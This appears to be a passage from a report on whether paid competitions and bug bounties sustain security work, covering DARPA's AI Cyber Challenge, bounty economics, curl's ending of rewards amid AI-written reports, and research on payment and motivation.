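The organisers planted 63 flaws in copies of real programs for the final. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 of them (86%) and repaired 43 (68%). A year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, estimate that basic methods could have solved roughly half of the planted flaws. One such method is fuzzing, which feeds software huge numbers of odd inputs until something crashes. But the teams'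 systems found 22 flaws that ordinary fuzzing missed, mainly because language models could work out what the code was meant to do.

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA initially counted 18. Woeste's *Hack to the Future* reports that outside engineers later reproduced 27 issues, although some weren't security problems by the projects' own standards, and an existing tool had already found one of them. These discoveries were useful whatever happened to the systems afterwards.

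### Published code that few people could run

AIxCC required any team that accepted prize money to publish its system as open-source software. Four teams did so on the day DARPA announced the winners, and the other three followed. AIxCC also keeps a public archive of the systems, the challenges and the competition's own software.

The published code was hard to use. In *OSS-CRS*, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined all seven systems more than half a year after the final and judged them "largely unusable" outside the teams that had built them, mainly because each depended on a cloud computing environment that the organisers had since shut down. Team Atlanta's winning system, Atlantis, needed more than 20 rented machines and 42 tebibytes of storage. The systems were also hard to take apart, so combining one team's bug-finder with another's repair tool would have meant rebuilding one inside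 the other.

That verdict was too harsh for some of the teams. Trail of Bits reports in *Buttercup is now open-source!* (2025) that, on the day of the results, it released a version of its system, Buttercup, that runs on an ordinary laptop and within a single project's budget. Chin and colleagues list two other teams with standalone versions and a fourth with instructions for running its system locally. When they presented the work in August 2026, they said only that most of the systems remained largely unusable. They also have an interest in the answer, since Team Atlanta led the development of OSS-CRS, the framework they offer as a remedy. But they were just as critical of Atlantis, Team Atlanta's winning entry.

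OSS-CRS lets different teams' systems run on one machine, share their findings and stay within a spending limit. Chin and colleagues moved Atlantis onto it and found ten previously unknown bugs in eight projects. *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) gives Team Atlanta's later total with the framework as 25 vulnerabilities in 16 projects. Atlantis, the winning system, outlasted the competition only because its makers later did work that the competition hadn't required.

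The rules could have required some of this work from the start. Zhang and colleagues suggest a separate track for systems that run on modest hardware, and more planning with open-source maintainers. They also found that the organisers had recorded the competition mainly for monitoring and scoring, which makes it hard for later researchers to study why one system succeeded where another failed.

### Paying for use after the contest

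DARPA set aside $1.4 million to pay finalists for using their systems on important real software after the contest, with up to $200,000 for each team. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026, when the payments ended, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux. The teams earned $830,000, an average of $10,000 per vulnerability. Since 41% of the money went unspent, prize money probably wasn't the main limit on the work.

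The work continued after March. Andrew Carney, who managed the challenge for DARPA, told Cybersecurity Dive that the teams were still finding and repairing flaws in other projects. Carney has a reason to present the programme as a success, but the teams' results since the final are substantial. Woeste reports that the team FuzzingBrain had found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects, and that maintainers had confirmed 43 of these vulnerabilities and repaired 36. Another finalist had found 12 in or around the Linux kernel and 10 in other software.

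These totals probably include work done while DARPA was still paying, so they can't be used to calculate what share of the work lasted. That would require a monthly count of each team's confirmed vulnerabilities before and after March 2026. The count should exclude reports that maintainers reject, because a system running unattended can produce many of them.

Maintainers still need people to check the results. Diecks reports that the OSS-CRS team reviewed 630 AI-written repairs and found that 20% to 40% were wrong despite passing every automatic test. A bad repair can stop a program from crashing without fixing the underlying flaw. The teams also learned that some maintainers disliked receiving a finished repair from a stranger's AI, and that reporting the problem first and attaching the repair as a suggestion was more polite.

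The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group that had advised the organisers, now hosts some of this work. In OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), Diecks describes a group in which former rivals meet every two weeks to compare results. OpenSSF also hosts OSS-CRS and FuzzingBrain's system. Georgia Tech (2026) lists mentoring, meetings and publicity as benefits of OpenSSF's acceptance of OSS-CRS, but not money for maintenance.

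### Owners, money and users

Software from hackathons, much smaller contests in which teams build a prototype in a day or a few days, has a similar problem. Ahmed Imam and colleagues traced the code of 22,183 hackathon projects and found that only about 9% of it had been written during the events. Roughly a third of that new code later appeared in other projects. This is a high rate of reuse for such hurried work, but it doesn't show that the original projects continued, because a copied file can be useful for years after the project it came from has ended.

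Alexander Nolte and colleagues studied whether the projects themselves continued after the event and found that a considerable number did. Winning was associated with continuing for a short time. Projects that survived in the long term tended to have a team with varied skills, technical ability suited to the project, and an intention to reach more users. A burst of activity straight after the event was associated with a lower chance of lasting, so sponsors should be wary of judging a contest by how busy the winners are in the following month.

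The AI contests fit this pattern fairly well. Gray Swan owns ART and has a commercial reason to maintain it, because it sells testing. ART also had users waiting before the contest began, since the sponsors wanted to know how their own models would do. The cyber challenge had capable owners too, but its intended users were less ready. Theori, which placed third, sells its system, Xint, to businesses but has signed agreements with fewer than five critical infrastructure operators. Some operators trust their own staff to find flaws, and others are interested but can't get permission.

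When a user did want help, the skills transferred more easily than the code. Trail of Bits has worked with the US health department to find and fix flaws in medical devices, which Cybersecurity Dive calls the biggest success so far in bringing the work to critical infrastructure. But these devices usually run compiled code that people can't easily read, so the company had to build an entirely new system. A count of Buttercup's users would not include this project, even though it grew out of what the company learned in the contest.

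Funding for maintenance is less certain. CyberScoop reported in August 2025 that all three winners planned to put most of their prizes into further development or ways to sell the technology. Theori now has paying customers. According to OpenSSF, Trail of Bits promised to use its winnings to maintain Buttercup. It has chosen not to build a business around the tool because that would fundamentally change the company. Once the winnings run out, Buttercup will need another source of money or volunteers to maintain it.

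## How well do security bug bounties hold on to researchers?

Security bug bounties have run for much longer than any AI safety contest, so they offer better evidence on whether researchers stay. Netscape started one in 1995 with a budget of $50,000. Google followed in 2010 and Facebook in 2011, and platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd then made bounties practical for smaller firms, as Wachs recounts in *Making Markets for Information Security* (2022). But most of the research covers programmes that were still paying, so it can't show what people would do without the money.

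### The surge after launch

*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) uses the date and size of every reward in 35 public HackerOne programmes up to February 2016. Discoveries typically surged within weeks of a launch and then fell roughly in line with t^−0.4, where t is the number of weeks since the programme opened. On that curve, the discovery rate falls to about 40% of its week 1 level by week 10, 21% by week 52 and 16% by week 104.

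The decline is steep at first and then very slow. On this curve, a sponsor who closed the programme after ten weeks would miss about two-thirds of the first year's bugs. Individual programmes could differ from this pattern. Twitter's discoveries stayed almost constant, and those at VKontakte, a Russian social network, peaked months after the launch. Maillart and colleagues suggest publicity or changes to the programmes as possible reasons but had no information to test either.

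### Why moving on pays

The model starts with a researcher who has found one bug in a programme. After each bug, the chance of finding another is β, a constant below 1, so the chance of finding at least k more is β^k. If β were 0.5, half of these researchers would find a second bug and one in eight would find a fourth. The reasoning is that each person's skills and habits of thought expose some flaws and miss others. Once someone has found the flaws they are suited to finding in a piece of software, more hours produce little, although a different person might still find plenty.

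Within a single programme, rewards tend to grow as a researcher finds more bugs, but not by enough to make up for the falling chance of finding that many. The total reward for ten bugs was about 25 times the reward for one, but reaching ten was about 71 times rarer. The expected payoff (the reward multiplied by the chance of reaching it) was therefore only about 35% as large for ten bugs as for one. Across all the programmes together, ten bugs paid about 17 times as much as one and were about 11 times rarer, so the expected payoff was 55% larger. So a researcher who wants to keep earning does better by moving to another programme.

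The model leaves out the time spent searching, and with a constant β it would eventually underestimate how often researchers find long runs of bugs, perhaps because some are much more skilled than others. But researchers did seem to follow the incentive to move to new programmes. In the paper's simplest regression, each new programme launched in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports that month at each existing programme. The effect was weaker for older programmes, contrary to what the team expected. Those programmes may already have lost the people most inclined to move.

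Maillart and colleagues advise companies to focus on recruiting new researchers rather than keeping those who have already done well. In their data, a programme with twice as many researchers found slightly more than twice as many bugs. This is sensible advice for a company that only wants its bugs found, but a funder who wants lasting capacity needs to know where the departing researchers go.

### Leaving a programme or leaving the trade

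A researcher who stops reporting flaws to Twitter may have given up security research or only moved to another programme, such as Uber's. Twitter's records would look the same in either case. The decay curve is a poor measure of both kinds of departure because it counts bugs instead of people. It would fall even if every researcher stayed but the easy flaws ran out.

A better test would follow individuals across programmes from year to year. Wachs assembled records that might allow this, covering more than 14,000 researchers and about 124,000 vulnerabilities on HackerOne between 2014 and 2021. The paper doesn't measure how long people stay, but it finds that researchers increasingly specialised in particular firms, which is some evidence against constant movement between programmes. People may try many programmes early on and settle with those that treat them well, or researchers who settle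 may stay active longer. The records cover only about a fifth of the vulnerabilities HackerOne handled, so a successful researcher who moved to private programmes could appear to have quit.

*Understanding the Heterogeneity of Contributors in Bug Bounty Programs* (2017) offers another explanation by distinguishing two kinds of participant. Some concentrate on one project, spend a lot of time on each bug, and think of themselves as security researchers or developers. Others move between programmes, and only they called themselves bounty hunters. A survey of self-described bounty hunters would therefore miss many of the people most attached to one piece of software.

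Moving between bounty programmes keeps researchers in the field only if there are enough programmes. Someone who has run out of ideas for jailbreaking one company's models probably has far fewer other places to use that skill than a web security researcher had even in 2016.

### When Google tripled its top reward

In July 2024, Google raised the rewards in its main bug bounty by up to about 200%, after paying much the same since 2013. The maximum for a flaw in its most sensitive products rose from $31,337 to $101,010. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compares the 18 months before the change with the six months after it, using 957 bugs from 487 researchers.

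The average number of bugs rose about 37%, from 35.4 to 48.3 a month. But when the team looked for a sudden jump in July 2024, it estimated 10 extra bugs a month, with a 95% confidence interval from 8 fewer to 28 more, so there is no clear causal effect on the total. The rise also disappears if Google Cloud bugs, about 40% of the earlier total, are left out. Cloud got its own bounty in October 2024, and publicity for that launch may explain part of the increase. On the other hand, a large grant in December drew some top researchers away from the rest of the programme.

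The elasticity of this response is the percentage change in the number of bugs divided by the percentage change in the average payment. For all bugs it was 37 ÷ 177, or about 0.21, so doubling the payment would go with roughly 21% more bugs. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) cites an earlier estimate by Sridhar and Ng that was also low, based on more than 3,800 months of HackerOne programmes.

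| Google bugs | Per month before | Per month after | Rise in average payment | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | 177% | 0.21 |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | 230% | 0.24 |
| Exceptionally good reports | 1.5 | 4.7 | 157% | 1.34 |
| Products with global impact | 0.3 | 3.3 | about 124% | 7.24 |

The response was much stronger for the most sensitive products and the best reports. The high figure of 7.24 is imprecise, since it rests on about six bugs before the change and 20 after it, and its confidence interval runs from 2.2 to 32.4. Reports of severe bugs as a group rose hardly more than reports of bugs in general. Still, the reward increase was meant to attract reports of flaws in the most important products, and Google got more of them.

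The improvement was expensive. The averages imply that monthly rewards rose from about $53,000 to $202,000, an increase of nearly $11,500 for each additional bug. That might be worth paying for a flaw that would let someone take over Google accounts, but not for a minor one.

Researchers who had taken part before the change found a larger share of the bugs in the two most responsive categories than before. Apparently they already had the ability and now had a reason to use it on harder targets. About the same number of newcomers joined each month, but a small group of them found far more bugs in their first six months than earlier newcomers had. None of this group came from Google's other bounties. Wang and colleagues think some may have come from other companies' programmes, in which case their arrival added skilled people to Google's programme but not to the field as a whole.

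The study explains these results by distinguishing professionals, for whom bounties are a major source of income, from incidental researchers, who come across a flaw while using a Google product. Incidental researchers are the majority, and once the reward is enough to make writing a report worthwhile, a larger one has little effect on them. This plausibly explains why larger rewards had so little effect on the total. It also suggests that a sponsor can't expect to build a much larger community just by raising the top prize.

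None of this measures retention directly. A "veteran" in the study is anyone who had submitted a report between 2018 and the start of the period in question, so the group includes people who sent one report years earlier and came back for the higher reward.

An appendix covers the programme through September 2025. The total number of bugs kept growing, as did the number of newcomers and the number of newcomers who found a real flaw. Bugs in the most sensitive products and exceptional reports tapered off later in the year, possibly because researchers had already found the easier ones in late 2024. If so, a large reward increase causes a surge and then a decline, much as a new launch does. By then, however, AI tools had made bug hunting easier and other companies had raised their own rewards, so Wang and colleagues don't attribute the 2025 growth to Google's increase.

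### What bug hunters say

For *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits* (2023), Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues asked 56 bug hunters to list what mattered to them, had 159 rate the resulting 54 factors, and interviewed 24. Money was the most important benefit, closely followed by learning and then enjoyment. In the team's statistical model, a hunter would rank money above learning about 53% of the time and above reputation about 80% of the time. Earlier researchers had expected reputation to matter much more.

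Researchers often learn from other people's work. Eighteen of the 24 interviewees said they studied reports that companies had published, and 22 described a community that shares information even though its members compete for the same bugs. Researchers can't learn this way from a bounty that keeps every report secret.

Hunters' biggest complaint was that companies replied slowly or not at all. Their second was disputes over how serious a bug was and what it should earn. They also disliked spending time on a flaw only to learn that someone else had reported it first, which usually means no payment. Two interviewees said they sometimes kept a possible bug to themselves to avoid an argument over whether it fell within the rules. A company might therefore keep more hunters by hiring staff to answer them than by raising its rewards, although the survey collected opinions and didn't test this.

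Twelve interviewees preferred newer programmes, generally because they expected more bugs to be left, as Maillart's model predicts. Six preferred older ones, partly because those companies had more experience handling reports. The absence of former hunters is a bigger limitation of the study. Most of the 159 probably came from a list of people with a recent public bug report, so anyone who had left in frustration had little chance of being asked.

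### A living for a few

In the same survey, just over half of the respondents spent less than ten hours a week on bounties, and about 10% spent 30 hours or more. Of the 115 who reported their bounty income, 90 had earned less than $30,000 in a year and 12 had earned at least $75,000. Less than $30,000 may still be a good living for some, since 64 of the 159 respondents lived in South Asia.

The platforms give a rosier impression. *Bug Bounties and FOSS*, by Ellis and Bollampalli, cites Bugcrowd as reporting that more than 60% of its hackers view bounties as a full-time occupation. The survey's figures are more convincing than Bugcrowd's, because Bugcrowd recruits hackers partly by presenting bounties as a career, and because a person can view bounties as an occupation without working full-time hours.

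Registrations are even less informative. Popular Science's *How digital bounty hunters search for software bugs—and money* put Bugcrowd's sign-ups at 300,000 in 2022. According to Ellis and Bollampalli, HackerOne has passed two million sign-ups, with about 400,000 valid reports and $300 million in payments. At most about a fifth of HackerOne's members can have filed a valid report, and the real share must be much lower because the most active hunters file hundreds.

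Ellis and Stevens, in *Bounty Everything*, argue that bounties are piecework that denies hackers the security a company's own staff have. Hunters earn nothing for unsuccessful searching, and the company that would pay them usually decides whether a bug qualifies. Katie Moussouris, who has helped large companies and governments set up bounties, told Ellis and Bollampalli that bounty work was "the worst gig economy job", since even an Uber driver gets paid for a completed ride. Ellis and Stevens also worry that cheap outside labour lets companies keep releasing faulty software.

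The interviews support much of this criticism. One hunter described "days or even weeks where I don't find any single bug", and five said the uncertainty kept them from working on bounties full time. But 14 valued being able to choose their hours. Irregular bounty income is easier to manage with a salary from another job, and four interviewees kept a full-time job for that reason. Part-time hunters may keep hunting longer than full-time ones because a bad month doesn't force them to quit.

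About 42% of the survey respondents who reported their experience had worked on bounties for at least three years. This is evidence that some people stay, but it can't be used to calculate a retention rate. The survey missed people who had left, and a growing field will have many beginners even if nobody leaves.

### Did bounties create a profession?

Bounties have helped turn finding software flaws into a paid occupation, but people were already doing it. Hackers were publishing flaws on a mailing list called Bugtraq from 1993, two years before Netscape offered any money. Netscape launched its bounty after some of that publicity had embarrassed it, and it required people who took the reward to keep their findings private. So at least at first, bounties partly paid people to keep quiet about flaws they were already looking for.

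Payment alone also did little to spread the practice, which grew slowly for the next 15 years. Wachs credits its later expansion largely to the platforms, which standardised how people report bugs and published each company's record of responding to them. Before that, hackers could rarely tell whether a company would pay them fairly or call the police. The internet economy was also growing quickly, so the platforms don't account for all of the expansion. The platforms have also concentrated control. *The platformization of cybersecurity* describes a market that a few large vendors increasingly organise, and the hunters who depend on them have little bargaining power.

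Legal protection also mattered. Sixteen of the 24 interviewees in the Akgul study considered it risky to work on a programme without a legal safe harbour, and six wouldn't do so. Bounties usually come with this protection, so it is hard to separate the effect of the protection from the effect of the money.

Bounty hunters may also keep using their skills after a bounty ends if an employer hires them. A public record of hacking well-known companies can substitute for a degree, and about 40% of hackers in a 2019 HackerOne survey said they took part to learn and build a career, although the sample wasn't representative. Uber designed its 2016 bounty partly to find people to hire. Maillart and colleagues warn that recruiting through bounties could discourage hunters who don't expect a job offer. A hunter who leaves bounties for a permanent security job is still a success for lasting capacity,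 even though the platform's figures would show only an inactive account.

Getting that first entry on a record is becoming harder. Oyama and colleagues list rules that platforms and companies have introduced since 2023, mostly in response to large numbers of poor AI-generated reports. The platform Immunefi allows new researchers one report a day until they earn their first payment. The bounty for Node.js, a widely used programming tool, blocks newcomers with no track record on HackerOne. Both rules let established hunters carry on but may prevent capable beginners from ever becoming established.

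## What happened when bug bounties stopped paying?

In 2026 some open-source projects lost or ended their bounties but kept accepting reports, so we can see what people do without the money. The best-documented case is curl, a free tool and code library for moving data over the internet, which runs in phones, cars and televisions. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has published figures on its security reports from before and after the payments ended.

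### Nearly seven years of rewards

Curl's bug bounty ran on HackerOne from April 2019 until 31 January 2026. Stenberg credits it with 87 confirmed vulnerabilities at a cost of just over $100,000, or roughly $1,150 each (*The pressure*, 2026, and earlier posts). The fixes for those vulnerabilities would still protect curl's users if every bounty hunter left.

According to Stenberg's *curl bug-bounty stats*, five of the 27 people rewarded by late 2024 had earned 44 of the 69 rewards. Harry Sintonen alone had earned 25, worth $29,620. A few others found real flaws but declined the money, so payment wasn't the only reason people reported them.

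Up to then, 73 of 477 reports (15%) had proved to be real vulnerabilities. In 2025 the confirmed rate fell below 5%, as people submitted long, confident AI-written reports of flaws that didn't exist. Volume also rose to three or four reports a week, about twice the earlier average (Stenberg, 2025, *From suspicion to published curl CVE*). At a confirmed rate of 5%, the maintainers had to read 20 reports to find one real flaw, up from about seven at 15%. Stenberg ended the payments to remove the incentive to make flaws up.

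The money may have been only part of the problem. Stenberg thought researchers might have found the easier flaws in the first five years, which would lower the share of confirmed reports in any ageing programme. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node.js and Rails, and found that their report volumes stayed flat or dipped slightly over the same year. If payment alone attracted junk reports, those projects should have had a surge too. Stenberg still suspected the money but couldn't explain why curl suffered more.

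### More reports, for nothing

Reports to curl fell substantially in February 2026, the first month without rewards. Most people may have been reporting for the money, or some may not have found the new address after Stenberg moved reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, a site that hosts software projects. GitHub's reporting system lacked features the team needed, so curl went back to HackerOne on 1 March, still without paying, and reports soon passed their old level.

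| Period | Rewards | Reports per week | Confirmed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to late 2024 | Yes | fewer than 2 | about 15% |
| 2025 | Yes | 3 to 4 (in September) | below 5% |
| Spring 2026 | No | more than 7 (by late May) | 15–16% |

Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* gives the confirmed rate for spring 2026. Curl was receiving twice as many reports as in 2025, the bounty's last full year, and each was at least three times as likely to be real. Curl was therefore learning of about six times as many real vulnerabilities a week, without paying for any of them.

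The maintainers struggled to keep up. By late May, Stenberg was spending almost every day on security reports and worrying about the rest of the team. In July they stopped accepting reports so that they could rest. Stenberg recalls that one person emailed a report anyway, which he ignored.

The break seems to have delayed reports more than it prevented them. In the 12 June issue of his newsletter, *Daniel's week*, Stenberg counted 18 vulnerabilities waiting for the June release, which came eight weeks after the previous one. The September release, whose cycle included July, fixed nine, and in the 16 October issue he counted 24 in the October release. Those two releases total 33 vulnerabilities in sixteen weeks, or about two a week, close to the spring pace.

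In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) announced 22 vulnerabilities for October, and two more turned up within days. The total was a record for one release cycle, even though the team had shortened the cycle by two weeks to fix a high-severity flaw, only the third that curl had rated that way since 2021.

Later that month, the curl team received about ten reports a day over a weekend and the following days, according to the 24 October issue. The team changed its rules again, and since 26 October it has asked people to report minor flaws openly on GitHub and has handled only the serious ones in private. Stenberg called this a survival strategy in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026). Reporting openly gives attackers a little more time to exploit a minor flaw, but it lets outsiders help assess and repair it.

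Reports have arrived unevenly since then. In one week in November, curl received eight, none of them a real vulnerability. By the 5 December issue, it had 19 vulnerabilities waiting for its next release and had postponed reviewing another 25 findings until after that. If curl announces all 19, its total for 2026 will be about 88 by Stenberg's counts, roughly as many as the bounty produced in nearly seven years. Some of the 88 probably date from January or earlier, when curl was still paying.

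### Loyalty or cheaper discovery?

More reports arrived after the payments ended than during them, so the lasting share is above 100% for any starting level below that of 2025. A result that high should not be credited to the bounty. Some people might keep reporting for free after a bounty ends, but it is hard to see why losing the rewards would make them report twice as much.

The extra reports almost certainly came from better AI tools. By October 2026, Stenberg said that every one of the hundreds of reports from the previous few months had involved AI. The 11 April issue of *Daniel's week* describes an informal poll in which more than twenty other open-source projects confirmed that they were also getting more reports of decent quality. Curl's decision about money can't explain the increase across all of those projects.

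In a talk that October, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) described the bug bounty as a product of the time when finding flaws was slow manual work and projects offered money to encourage people to do it. If a person can now find a flaw with a few prompts, a credit in curl's security advisory may be reward enough. The rise in reports could therefore have happened without anyone becoming more committed to curl. The rise also doesn't rule out crowding out among the people curl used to pay, since reports from newcomers could easily have hidden the departure of those earlier contributors.

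A fairer test would compare curl with similar projects that kept paying. HackerOne made that comparison for 2025 and could repeat it for 2026. If reports to the paying projects also doubled, ending the rewards made little difference to the number curl received. If they tripled, curl received about a third fewer reports than it would have with rewards.

There is better evidence that ending the rewards improved quality. By spring, invented flaws had almost disappeared from the reports curl received, while people running paid programmes were still complaining about them. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* says submissions to Bugcrowd more than quadrupled over three weeks in March, and that most were false alarms or low-quality AI findings. The software company Nextcloud paused its bounty in April for the same reason. This fits Stenberg's suspicion that rewards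 attract people who will submit anything that might pay.

But the timing doesn't fit that explanation well. Stenberg dates the improvement from the return to HackerOne in March, a month after the money stopped. Better AI tools would also have produced fewer invented flaws. Programmes also differ in what they count as a bad report. About 43% of curl's reports in 2026 described ordinary bugs with no effect on security. Curl's maintainers are usually glad to fix those, but a bounty programme might class many of them as invalid.

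### Who kept reporting

When the bounty ended, Stenberg predicted that the best reporters would carry on without it. Whether they do matters more for lasting capacity than the total number of reports. In mid-2026 he wrote that most reports come from first-time reporters, many of them using pseudonyms. This may have been just as true when the project paid bounties, and a few loyal experts could still be finding many of the worst flaws.

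Curl publishes every report once the team has dealt with it, so a researcher could check how many of the 27 people it had paid by late 2024 have reported anything since February 2026. The top five would be the most informative, because they had earned nearly two-thirds of the rewards.

Some of the new reporters were paid by someone other than curl. Luna Tong, who works at Anthropic, found October's high-severity flaw with the company's new scanning service. In June an engineer from Trail of Bits spent a week examining curl's code in a collaboration with OpenAI and listed 22 issues, one of which the team was treating as a real vulnerability. This help cost curl no money, and the AI companies presumably gain some publicity from it. If the companies lost interest, it could end as abruptly as a bounty does.

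### Node.js would be a cleaner test

For several years curl's rewards had come from the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that HackerOne ran with money from software companies. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* reports that the fund had awarded more than $1.5 million since 2012. On 27 March 2026 the fund stopped taking new submissions. HackerOne (2026) explained that AI had shifted the balance between the number of flaws people found and the capacity of open-source projects to fix them.

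The fund had always tried to support both. It paid only after a project had fixed a flaw and announced it, and it gave 80% of each reward to the finder and 20% to the project.

Node.js had taken part since 2016 and had no budget of its own for rewards, so its bounty stopped too. The project said in *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* that it would still accept reports through HackerOne and handle them as before. Node.js is a better test than curl because its maintainers didn't end the rewards in response to bad reports or move to a new platform at the same time.

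The published figures mostly describe the months before the fund paused. OpenJS Foundation (2026), which supports Node.js, counted more than 30 invalid reports between 15 December and 15 January. Node.js then began requiring a minimum reputation score on HackerOne. Its security releases in January and March, both before the pause, fixed 17 vulnerabilities.

Monthly counts of valid and invalid reports since the bounty ended would show how many people still report without pay. They would need to be compared with counts from a project that still pays, because improving AI tools could also have changed the number of reports. The reputation rule is a smaller complication, since it had already turned some beginners away while the bounty was open.

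The maintainers had also noticed that many reports were similar, presumably because people were using the same AI models. In February the project's security lead proposed handling reports in public, partly because a flaw that anyone with a capable model can find is hardly a secret. Duplicates also weaken the case for a bounty, because if ten people are likely to find the same flaw within a month, the reward mostly affects who gets paid, not whether the flaw is found.

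### Google closes one door

Unlike a volunteer project, Google can afford both rewards and professional staff to check reports, but it still had to pause part of a bounty. In March 2026 it began requiring stronger proof for reports to its open-source programme, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026). A fix that the affected project had already adopted counted as proof. The stricter rule evidently wasn't enough, and in October Google temporarily stopped accepting reports of flaws in its open-source products. Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, attributes the decision to a sharp rise in automated submissions, many of them invalid.

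Google still runs bounty programs. Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* reports that the company paid researchers a record $17.1 million in 2025 and expected to pay more in 2026. But it now prefers a short report with a working demonstration of the flaw, since AI can easily produce a long and detailed explanation. A demonstration is harder to fake, and it moves some of the checking from Google's staff to the researcher.

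### When repair is the scarce part

Finding flaws used to be the expensive part of securing software. In the October talk, Stenberg quoted an example from Contrast Security, a company that sells security software. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000 in staff time. Each finding therefore cost about 9 cents to generate and would cost $36 to check, roughly 400 times as much. Contrast has a reason to pick a dramatic case, but even a ratio a tenth as large would overwhelm a volunteer project.

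Even more accurate reports take work to handle. After curl signed up for Anthropic's scanner, it received 45 supposed vulnerabilities in a single email on 5 November. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that five were real vulnerabilities and 36 were ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs, and one had the problem backwards, so its suggested fix would have created the flaw it warned about. In total, 41 of the 45 reports identified something that needed fixing, and eleven of those bugs were still waiting two weeks later.

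The 11% confirmed rate isn't quite comparable with earlier ones, because curl had begun to use a stricter definition of a vulnerability, partly to cope with the workload. An official vulnerability takes far more work than an ordinary bug because it needs a detailed public advisory.

The Internet Bug Bounty gave projects 20% of each reward, which was too little to cover the work of assessing reports. A project got $200 from a $1,000 reward. If 15% of reports were confirmed, that came to $30 for each report the maintainers had to read, and if 5% were confirmed, it came to $10. Assessing one report can take several people hours or days, and the $200 also had to pay for fixing the bug.

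Stenberg noted in April that very few of the people who report flaws ever contributed a repair. A sponsor that pays only for findings is therefore training people to find flaws, a kind of work that has become plentiful, and leaving the scarce work of repair to someone else.

Suppose a team can handle ten reports a week. If seven arrive, a reward that attracts two more will get two more flaws assessed. If 14 arrive, the queue already grows by four a week, and the same reward makes it grow by six. The extra reports might still be worth having if they concerned very serious flaws, which is roughly what Google got when it raised the rewards for its most sensitive products. But the same overworked team would have to find the serious reports in the queue.

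AI companies that run their own bounties are better placed than curl because they employ staff to triage reports, but they can still fall behind on fixes. If a company already knows of more jailbreaks than it can block, paying for another does little for safety unless it is more serious than the known ones.

Curl has found some help with repairs outside its bounty. By late November it had accepted code from more than 200 people in 2026, more than in any earlier year. Of the 14 people who had made at least ten accepted changes, five were newcomers. Stenberg thinks the public reports gave volunteers something to start on and that AI tools gave many of them the confidence to try. Ten accepted changes from one person are a much better sign of lasting capacity than a single pseudonymous report, though it is too soon to know whether these contributors will stay. Their work also needs checking.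 Curl now limits each contributor to two open proposals at a time because the quality of AI-assisted ones varies.

Some sponsors have begun to fund this stage. InfoWorld reports that Google, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud division, Microsoft and OpenAI have provided $12.5 million to supply AI tools that help open-source maintainers process reports. That is about eight times what the Internet Bug Bounty had awarded since 2012. Stenberg had instead asked companies that depend on curl to buy support contracts so that the project could pay more developers. The July pause gave them another reason to do so, since the team promised to keep helping paying customers while it ignored everyone else, but no new customers signed up.

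## Does paying volunteers weaken or build the habit of contributing?

Curl received more reports after it stopped paying rewards, but better AI tools probably explain the rise, so this case can't show how payment affects people's willingness to work unpaid. Psychologists and economists have proposed two opposing views of that effect. On the crowding-out view, people who once did a task for its own sake begin to see it as paid work, and when the pay stops they do less of it than before they were paid. On the habit view, payment gets people to repeat a task until it becomes routine or they become good at it, so some of the extra activity continues after the pay stops.

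Suppose someone tests AI models for fun for two hours a week, then for six hours a week during a paid contest. If they drop to one hour afterwards, the lasting share is (1 − 2) ÷ (6 − 2), or −25%. If they settle at three hours, it is +25%. A return to exactly two hours could mean that the money had no lasting effect, or that the two effects cancelled out. Someone who had never tested a model before the contest can't do less testing afterwards than before, so a simple before-and-after count can reveal crowding out only among people who already did the work unpaid.

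### The laboratory evidence

Most of the evidence for crowding out comes from short experiments. Researchers typically reward some participants for working on a task such as a puzzle, stop the rewards, and then measure how long people continue when they are free to do something else. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) pooled 128 studies in *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards*. Rewards for just doing the task reduced this later free-choice activity by 0.40 standard deviations, rewards for finishing it by 0.36, and rewards for doing it well by 0.28. A fall of 0.40 means that the average rewarded person continued less than about 66% of the unrewarded group did. The first two kinds of reward reduced self-reported interest in the task by less than half as much. Praise increased free-choice activity.

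Other psychologists have disputed this conclusion since before the 1999 analysis. A 1994 meta-analysis by Cameron and Pierce found that the harm was limited and easy to prevent. Deci, Koestner and Ryan called that analysis seriously flawed in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education* (2001). Critics of the 1999 analysis replied with a new meta-analysis, *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation*, whose subtitle calls the effects a myth. It concludes that rewards don't generally harm motivation and that they increase it on tasks people find dull.

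The result for dull tasks makes sense, since payment can't crowd out an interest that nobody had. It suggests that a sponsor can safely pay for tedious safety work, such as checking reports or removing duplicates. Paying for work that people already enjoy is riskier. Even there, laboratory results are weak evidence about whether volunteers will still be contributing a year later. Unlike people solving a puzzle in an experiment, volunteers may have colleagues, a reputation and hard-won skills that keep them involved after their interest fades.

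### Paid gym visits

The best-known evidence that paying people can build a habit comes from gyms. In 2009 the economists Gary Charness and Uri Gneezy reported that students who had been paid to visit a gym repeatedly over a month still went more often than the control groups after the payments stopped.

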